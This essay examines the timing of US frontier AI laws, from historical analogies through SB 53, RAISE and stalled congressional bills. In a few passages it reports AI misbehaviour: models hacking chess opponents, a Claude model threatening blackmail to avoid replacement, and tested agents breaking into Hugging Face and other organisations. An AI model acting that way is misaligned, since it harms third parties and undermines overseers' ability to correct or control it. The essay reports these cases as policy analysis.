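In autumn 1937, the Tennessee company Massengill sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the company hadn't tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The federal drug law of 1906 hadn't required Massengill to show that its product was safe. Officials could seize the medicine mainly because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

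A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933, but manufacturers, and publishers that depended on drug advertising, had helped delay it. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The act required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin treat the deaths as important but don't think a tragedy turns into a law by itself. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and their allies had to persuade people that the cause was a gap in the law. If they had instead blamed one careless company, Congress might have settled for punishing Massengill. Because the officials succeeded, the disaster also affected what the law required. Earlier bills had concentrated on labels, advertising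 and harmful ingredients, and the duty to show safety before sale was added after the deaths.

It's less certain that the deaths determined the date. One of the main disputes delaying the bill was whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising. Congress settled it in March 1938, three months before the drug law passed, with a separate law that favoured the Trade Commission. From this one case, we can't tell whether Congress would have passed a weaker drug law in 1938 without the deaths or let the bill die again.

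The elite-interest account explains this case least well. Much of the industry had spent five years resisting or weakening the bill. Peltzman argued that established companies benefited later, but even if they did, that doesn't show that they sought the testing requirement.

### Airlines that asked for rules

Aviation supports that account better. Stunt pilots toured the country in the 1920s in surplus military aircraft, and their frequent crashes frightened people who might have bought tickets. One of the comments on *Regulatory lags for New Technology* recounts that industry leaders thought aviation would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. They urged the government to act, President Coolidge appointed a board to investigate, and its report favoured federal regulation. Opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states.

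The airlines faced much the same problem as the two AI developers deciding how long to test. An airline couldn't protect itself by being careful, because passengers blamed flying in general for every crash. A licensing system would remove the worst pilots and reassure passengers.

This explains why companies wanted a law, but the same reason applied in 1920. Their position changed in 1925, when Congress let the Post Office hire private companies to carry airmail, which gave some firms a steady income from flying and a business worth protecting. That September, the navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, an army officer publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence, and Coolidge appointed the board within days.

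The companies' demand, the safety problem and the scandal all came before the Act, so the Act is consistent with each account. The airmail contracts seem the most useful evidence, because they changed what the industry stood to gain shortly before the law passed. But evidence from other countries suggests that American companies' wishes weren't essential. The same comment dates aviation regulation to 1920 in Britain and 1921 in the Soviet Union, which had no private airline lobby.

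### A danger that never got its own law

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* traces the idea of reprogramming bacteria to the late 1960s, so researchers were discussing the dangers within about a decade of imagining the technique.

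In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued safety guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding. Companies that took no federal money could ignore them, though many promised to comply. Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The closest thing to a general legal duty came from local governments, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed an ordinance on the research in 1977.

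A funding condition falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule, because a public authority can punish those who break it but anyone can avoid it by refusing the money. Governments would find it hard to regulate frontier developers this way, since private investors pay for most of their model training. Governments could attach conditions to public contracts, but a company could give up the contracts.

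All three accounts can explain why Congress didn't pass a statute. Scientists were respected and organised, and they lobbied against the bills. The need for a statute also seemed to shrink, as new experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than researchers had feared and the guidelines dealt with much of the remaining risk. And no accident occurred to keep the public worried. Studying recombinant DNA alone can't separate these explanations, because all three conditions were present and each made a statute less likely.

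### Why one law can fit several accounts

Successful laws often have both public-spirited and self-interested supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle called this a coalition of "Bootleggers and Baptists", after American rules on alcohol sales. Baptists supported the rules on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited when legal shops had to close. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* summarises the theory as holding that durable social regulation needs demand from both groups. A historian who looks at only one group will therefore attribute a law to regulatory capture alone or to public need alone.

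The same goes for accidents. When electric wires killed people and started fires in New York in the 1880s, Edison's company used the deaths to argue that its direct current was safer than its rivals' alternating current. *The Old AI*, an essay on early electricity, points out that neither is inherently more dangerous. Wiring did need to be safer, but Edison's company also had a commercial motive, so any rule that followed could have been seen as a victory for either safety or Edison.

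What changed shortly before a law passed can help explain its timing. Boilers and stunt flying had been dangerous for years, so the danger alone can't explain when the laws passed. The *Wabash* decision and the airmail contracts were more recent, so they are better candidates. Looking for recent changes can still mislead, because some events only look decisive in hindsight. Steamboats had disasters in many years when Congress did nothing, and historians have less reason to write about those disasters.

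### The technologies missing from the list

City Journal claims that every consequential technology has led to new regulations, and often to new agencies, citing railroads, radio, drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. But a list made by starting from regulators and working back to inventions will leave out any invention that has no regulator. In 2013, *Regulatory lags for New Technology* observed that computer software was mostly unregulated, though it was already decades old and hugely important. Most such lists omit software, even though it is the technology closest to AI and therefore the most relevant comparison.

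Leaving out technologies that governments never regulated makes the average lag too short. Suppose ten technologies appeared forty years ago. Governments regulated four of them after 5, 10, 20 and 25 years and never regulated the other six. The average of the four known lags is 15 years, but more than half of the technologies have gone 40 years without a rule. Parinandi avoided this mistake in his telegraph data by keeping states without a rule in the sample until 1860. No one has done the same across technologies, partly because nobody has a complete list of inventions that might have been dangerous enough to regulate.

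A list of recent technologies with laws will always make modern governments look quick, because it leaves out the technologies still waiting for one. If a technology appeared four years ago and is on the list, its law must have taken under four years, while a technology that will wait thirty years isn't on the list yet.

Collections of failures have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency looked for delays between warnings and action, and its second collection added cases such as lead in petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The warnings in these cases proved right, which makes the delays look inexcusable. But officials also received warnings that proved wrong, and they couldn't always tell at the time which warnings were right. The second collection did discuss false alarms, as Hansen and Gee (2014) note, but a reader who saw only the disasters would conclude that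 governments should have acted on every warning.

The first law also tends to come sooner when more governments can pass one. If each of fifty states independently has a 5% chance of passing a law on a new technology in any year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will act in the first year, although a typical state will wait more than 13 years. The first telegraph law and SB 53 both came from countries with many legislatures that could act separately. Comparing either with a law from Congress means comparing the quickest of many legislatures with a single one.

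## Why did US states legislate first?

With fifty state legislatures, the United States was always likely to get a state law on frontier AI before a federal one. That doesn't explain why California was first, or why its law came in 2025 rather than 2024. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Both bills used the same basic compute threshold and went to the same governor, so comparing them narrows down what could explain the different outcomes.

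### Two bills by the same author

SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for what their models did. Its final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped to create, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they are doing about the risk.

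SB 53 also changed a lot in its last two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as of 16 July, with the committee's own amendments. The same committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists the cuts made since 16 July.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
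|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some fine-tuned models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish risk assessments, and the reasons for any release that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
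| Shutting a model down | Must be able to | Must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who updates the thresholds | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The attorney general | The legislature, on a department's advice |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or imminent danger | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

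SB 1047 contained several provisions that SB 53 does not. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for the next. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and asked a court to order a developer to stop. Cloud companies would have had to check whether their customers were planning to train a frontier model.

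Legislators widened SB 53's definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But they narrowed the incidents that developers must report. In July, these included any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, developers had to report such incidents only if they caused death or injury. The break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems in 2026 might have met the July definition.

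### The governor's decision

The legislature supported both bills about equally. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). An earlier Senate vote on SB 53 was 37 to 0, but the bill was then mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

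The lighter bill therefore won no more senators than the stricter one. Newsom's veto caused the delay, and the Assembly's 48 votes for SB 1047 were six short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Although experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, both houses of California's legislature passed it. This casts doubt on the idea that developers were simply too strong in California for a tough law.

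In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could make the public feel safe while smaller models became just as dangerous. He complained that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress didn't.

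The first two objections apply at least as well to SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold, reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, and takes no account of how customers use a model. Newsom also called adaptability critical, but SB 1047 was more adaptable, since a state agency would have revised its thresholds every year. If these objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

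His other two objections applied only to the vetoed bill. SB 53 sets no standards for the models themselves, and by 2025 he had the evidence he had asked for. After the veto, he appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. It published its final report on 17 June 2025, and Wiener amended SB 53 three weeks later. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls the report a roadmap for regulating frontier AI.

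The report helps explain when the law was signed. Newsom was unlikely to sign a frontier AI bill before the experts had finished, and California's legislature sends most of its bills to the governor at the end of the summer, so September 2025 was about the earliest he could have signed one. The report explains the law's contents less well. It recommended outside assessment of models, and in July the committee added annual audits to put this into practice. By September the audits had been removed, and the committee wrote that the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns".

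Newsom may also have commissioned the report for political reasons. If he had already decided to sign a milder bill the following year, the support of three well-known academics would have been useful. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking the administration for working with him to refine the bill. That cooperation may matter more than any of the stated reasons, because Newsom was unlikely to veto a bill his administration had helped refine.

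Federal policy had also changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom cited guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By September 2025 the federal reporting duty had ended, and a new administration had dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The governor's press release presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government, which supports the functional-need account. But Congress had not legislated on this in 2024 either, so the need for a state law already existed then.

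The committee's September analysis also cites several experiments from after the veto. In one, AI models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent. In another, a Claude model that had learned of an engineer's affair indicated that it would blackmail him to avoid being replaced. These results gave Newsom more reason to act than he'd had in 2024, but they supported a strict law at least as much as a mild one.

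### What the companies said, and when

Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry to defeat SB 1047, which would have become a de facto national standard. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that OpenAI opposed the bill. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, while Elon Musk, who ran the developer xAI, endorsed it.

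Anthropic's position changed as legislators amended the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. On 21 August, two days after one of them and a week before the Assembly voted, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, calls this a hedged statement from a company that had initially opposed the bill. The week before Anthropic's letter, eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom to warn of damage to California's innovation economy.

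AI Now says that Newsom vetoed the bill under immense pressure. The order of events is consistent with that, but he had reasons to protect the industry even without lobbying. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which pay taxes and employ voters there.

The committee's July summary of SB 53's supporters listed no frontier developer. The September summary listed Anthropic, which had announced its support on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. The cuts may have won that support. Equally, Anthropic may have been waiting for a final text and would have backed the July version too. CSIS notes that the company had already proposed its own transparency rules to legislators while they were debating the main state bills. That proposal left out security measures, which SB 53 includes, so the legislature didn't simply copy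 it.

Most organised opponents of SB 53 stayed opposed. On 11 September, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still against the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended again. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts. OpenAI opposed the bill while the legislature was considering it and endorsed it later. Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed.

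This is roughly the order the elite-interest account predicts. Anthropic already wanted a law of this kind and had little to lose, so it was the first developer to support the bill, which passed soon afterwards. But one developer's support, three weeks before the signature, can't explain why Wiener had a bill ready or why Newsom had spent a year preparing to sign one. The companies' influence is easier to see in which provisions were cut than in when the bill became law.

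### New York waits for California

In both New York and California, the governor decided when the state's frontier AI bill became law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. If Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it immediately, New York would have had the first American statute on frontier AI. She signed it in December, after California had enacted SB 53.

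New York's legislature passed RAISE even though trade groups representing Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it in 2025 and Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised it. The companies had more success once the bill reached Governor Hochul. New York's governors often agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to change it afterwards through "chapter amendments", and Hochul's changes brought RAISE closer to SB 53.

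According to CSIS, an earlier version of the text covered models that had cost over $100 million in computing power and some cheaper "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger one. Legislators had probably added the distilled models because of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025. The final version replaced both tests with California's revenue test. It also broadened the law by adopting California's lower figure of 50 deaths and its concern with loss of control.

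Copying California explains most of this. Lima-Strong (2025) had suggested in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that SB 53 could become a template, and Mulligan and Shleifer point out that a second state saves money by borrowing a law. But copying can't explain why New York also dropped its protections for whistleblowers, since California's law has them. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. They may have dropped the distillation test for a technical reason, since developers could escape it by making small, powerful models in other ways.

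### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, breaks the pattern by requiring outside evaluation, a duty that California and New York had both removed under pressure. The legislature had approved the bill by June, so the AI agent escapes that came to light later that summer can't have caused the vote. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which began in April, could have influenced it.

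OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill requiring audits while the legislature was still considering it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. The description fits SB 315. Anthropic was backing a competing bill. OpenAI's endorsement came more clearly before passage than its late support for SB 53, but the Illinois bill was stricter. Its audits don't start until 2028, which may have made them easier to accept. OpenAI may also have preferred this bill to whatever Illinois would otherwise have passed.

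California returned to outside checking in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. In 2025, AI Now described a March draft of SB 813 as letting developers certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as protection against lawsuits. A law like that would be strong evidence for the elite-interest account, because it would give developers valuable legal protection that they couldn't give themselves. But the legislature may have rewritten the bill or removed that protection in the year and a half after the draft.

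OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly in Massachusetts. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill there, some weeks after Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports on the results, and allowed the attorney general to sue for civil penalties. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. Within a few months, OpenAI had supported compulsory audits in Illinois and a bill without them in Massachusetts. The two companies also disagreed with each other, so the industry had no single view on how strict a state law should be.

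### Making many state laws look like one

OpenAI plans to get similar laws passed in enough states to create something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this approach "reverse federalism". In the usual account of American federalism, states try different policies and Congress may later adopt the one that works.

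An invented example shows why a developer would want state laws to match. Suppose the first state law costs it $5 million to comply with, and each further law costs $200,000 if it copies the first or $3 million if it differs. Ten matching laws would cost $6.8 million, while ten different ones would cost $32 million. Once California has a law, the developer has good reason to want other states to copy it, though it would spend even less if they passed nothing.

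A company in this position is likely to endorse a mild bill where some law looks likely, especially if a stricter one is competing with it. It has less reason to promote a bill in a state that is doing nothing. OpenAI's choice in Massachusetts fits this prediction well. Illinois also had two competing bills, though the one OpenAI chose went further than California's law.

Gizmodo suggests that if the Illinois bill passed, OpenAI would have shaped the basic rules it must follow in three of the largest Democratic states. That overstates the company's influence in California, where it had opposed SB 53. Reverse federalism could explain why later state laws came quickly and looked alike, but it requires a first law to copy, and OpenAI didn't want the first one. Gizmodo also cites an estimate that tech companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025, but this total reveals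 little about particular bills because the companies lobbied on many other subjects too.

### Do strict bills fail because they are strict?

CSIS concludes from its comparison of state bills that the heaviest approaches failed, while moderate ones that follow industry practice became law. This is accurate as a description.

The lightness of a bill's requirements is a weaker explanation for whether it passed. Of the six state bills CSIS compared, three had passed by the end of June 2026, two were still under discussion in Michigan and Massachusetts, and only SB 1047 had clearly failed. Both houses had passed SB 1047, so its failure came down to one governor's decision. Illinois's bill passed even though it includes the audits that legislators elsewhere considered too heavy. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, hadn't passed, although it is among the lightest of the six.

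The process of passing a bill also makes it more moderate. Legislators and lobbyists negotiate mostly over bills that look likely to pass, so these lose their toughest provisions, while a bill with no chance may keep all of its clauses. If SB 53 had died in July 2025, it would have been recorded as a strict bill with annual audits and a $10 million penalty. Some bills therefore look moderate because they were going to pass, so comparing final texts will exaggerate how much moderation helps bills pass.

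CSIS found that lawmakers in different states coordinated their work, and that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in each debate. Some of the groups also had the same funders. The state laws are therefore not independent cases, and the similarities among the three may be the result of a single negotiation.

### Party, ideology and the economy

Most statistical research on state AI bills predates the laws on frontier developers. Parinandi, for example, found that economic trouble made states less likely to adopt AI policies. The same research found that Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills that protected consumers. Those bills covered many uses of AI, and none resembled SB 53.

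Party seems to matter for frontier AI laws. All the listed sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 were Democrats, and the first three states to pass such laws usually vote Democratic. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after Democratic members of Congress urged him to, and many other states with Democratic majorities haven't passed a comparable law. Democratic control may make a law possible in a state, but it doesn't explain much about when the state passes one.

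The economic finding is harder to apply. If legislators avoid AI rules because they fear blame for lost jobs, a rule that affects only a few rich companies should worry them less than one that affects every employer who uses AI. That could be one reason frontier laws passed, though three states are too few to test it properly.

### How much does an endorsement prove?

People often treat a company's support for a bill as proof that the company got the law it wanted. The following numbers are an invented illustration of how weak that evidence can be. Suppose someone initially thinks the elite-interest and functional-need accounts are equally likely to explain a law, so the odds between them are one to one. A leading developer then endorses the bill before it passes. If the elite-interest account is right, the probability of such an endorsement is 0.8. If the functional-need account is right,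 it is 0.4, because a company may also endorse a useful law that costs it little or that its leaders believe in. The new odds are

1 × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2,

or two to one in favour of the elite-interest account. That account has gone from a 50% to a 67% chance of being right, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

Endorsements in a second and third state add little evidence, because a company that follows reverse federalism will endorse copies of a law it has already accepted, whichever account explains the first endorsement. If each later endorsement has a probability of 0.95 under one account and 0.90 under the other, the odds rise from 2 to only about 2.2. They would reach 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, only if each endorsement were new information and doubled the odds again.

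In a third account, accidents, attention and elections determine the timing. Suppose the probability of an endorsement under this account is 0.6, since companies may back a bill when public pressure makes it look unstoppable. If all three accounts start out equally likely, the endorsement raises the elite-interest account to 44%, leaves the attention account at 33% and lowers the functional-need account to 22%, so even the leading account is more likely to be wrong than right.

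Drafting records and private messages could change the odds much more, because they can contain evidence that is improbable under all but one of the accounts. For example, an email in which a developer proposed a clause and told its directors that it would slow down a competitor might have a probability of 0.2 under the elite-interest account and 0.02 under the functional-need account. That email alone would multiply the odds of the elite-interest account relative to the functional-need account by ten.

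For SB 53, the most useful record would show who asked to remove the audits between July and September 2025, and whether Anthropic made its support conditional on their removal. The committee said the cuts addressed opponents' concerns, but not which opponent had raised which concern. Messages between Wiener and the governor's staff could show when Newsom decided what he would sign. If he had decided before the companies softened their positions, their endorsements can't have caused his decision. In New York, the question is whether Hochul's office or the companies first proposed California's text as the model.

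Such records would need careful reading, because lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence in reports to the people who pay them, and the most important conversations may have taken place by phone.

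## Why has the US Congress taken longer?

Congress can pass laws on AI. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to share AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. National Law Review describes its support as strong and bipartisan. But Congress has passed nothing comparable for frontier AI developers. On 4 December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas a final bill would contain.

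Every federal bill has to get through committees, the Senate and the president, so these hurdles alone can't explain why one bill passes and another waits. But they mean that many people have to agree, and on frontier AI those people have disagreed most stubbornly about what should happen to state laws.

### Eight committees for one bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It went further than California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three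 years from regulating how companies build AI models.

The draft also dealt with research funding, school lessons, teacher training and fraud. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), each subject belongs to a different House committee, and a single bill would have gone to as many as eight of them. If each committee independently had an 80% chance of approving its part, the chance that all eight would approve was 0.8^8, or about 17%. The sponsors therefore split the draft into 11 bills. Those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

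When the draft was split, the rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was referred mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the draft could be recombined for a single floor vote in December. The split let measures such as research funding move ahead, but the most disputed part may have needed those measures to attract votes.

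Committee leaders have a reason to keep AI divided among committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Still, committees probably explain less of the delay than their number suggests, because House leaders can limit or bypass them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the Speaker decides how long the Science Committee may keep the bill. House leaders can also bring a bill to the floor without waiting for a committee. The current Speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

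### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before the Senate can vote on them. Republicans have led both houses for the past two years without 60 Senate seats, and Democrats won't have 60 either when they take over in January.

In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold by putting a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, so the 60-vote rule can't explain its defeat.

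The Senate can also reach 60 votes on subjects close to AI. On 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits, which would also have regulators protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. The bill places no safety duties on model developers, but the vote suggests that a frontier AI bill could reach 60 if the parties agreed on its contents.

### A president who prefers self-policing

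Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

No frontier AI bill has reached Trump, so nobody knows which ones he would veto. But his administration has opposed even a fairly light state bill in Utah, which covered safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A Republican had written the bill, and it died in a Republican-controlled chamber. Members of Congress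 therefore have good reason to expect White House opposition to a stricter federal bill.

Trump's position has moved a little, though. In May, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to consider requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. The order Trump signed in early June was much weaker, even though he needed no votes from Congress to adopt the stricter rule.

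Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a veto by attaching a measure to a bill the president badly needs. In November members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Trump has vetoed a defense bill before, in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Export limits bind chip makers and their customers rather than model developers, but lawmakers could attach a frontier AI rule in the same way.

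### Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

The preemption dispute has lasted longer than any of the bills. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up the task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president needs a statute to displace state laws reliably, and this gives Congress something to offer him.

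Companies want preemption enough to accept some duties in return. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is better evidence of what the industry says is at stake than of what the government would save.

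Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in place. Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents within 15 days, as California does, while New York required reports within 72 hours. New York's deadline would no longer apply under a ceiling but would survive under a floor, which would override only state deadlines longer than 15 days. A developer that wants one national rule would gain a lot from a ceiling but little from a floor, because under a floor it would still have to check for stricter state rules.

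The June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state rules about building models. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, was narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group ARI objected that this version, unlike the draft, had no expiry date.

State laws have made the dispute harder to settle. They give companies a reason to ask for a federal law that preempts them, but they also give state politicians laws to defend, and both effects grow the longer Congress waits. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. If Congress had acted before any state did, a uniform national rule would have displaced almost no state law.

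A bill can stall even when people like most of it. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. Congress might have passed a bill if those had been the only questions, but each side has reason to withhold its votes on these duties until it gets what it wants on state law.

### What Congress did after the Hugging Face intrusion

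In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. On 26 August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

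The intrusion fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unusual, harmed an identifiable company and suggested that worse could follow. The way people found out fits less well, because the details came out over six weeks and OpenAI had time to prepare its account. The intrusion also killed nobody, unlike the steamboat and drug disasters.

Members of Congress proposed a lot in the following months. The table also includes two measures from before the intrusion, for comparison.

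| Measure | First public | Main proposal | Progress reported by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | 27 April | Combine more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers | No committee had debated and voted on it |
| Great American AI Act draft | 4 June | Safety plans, audits, three-year freeze on state laws | Split into bills; the Science Committee approved its share |
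| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In committee; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Developers must be able to shut systems down; government may order it | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Federal standards for controlling AI agents | Proposed |
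| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | By November | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents | Proposed |

None of these had become law by early December, and no floor vote on any of them had been reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, according to Axios. Congress also held two hearings in the first week of December, but these were about Nvidia and chip exports.

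The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, which may have helped the bill get noticed but can't have inspired much of its text. The bill grew out of the June draft, and Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Rep. Lori Trahan had said on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year". A summary of the bill by Trahan's office (2026) has the date of OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July, in its file name. That summary already included the bill's most drastic power, which would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

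The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a reaction, though its wording raises doubts. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it, also on 23 July. It would cover incidents outside "structured testing", in systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not have applied to the summer's best-known incident. Either Lieu and Moran had drafted it with other dangers in mind, or they wrote it too quickly to check whether it covered the intrusion.

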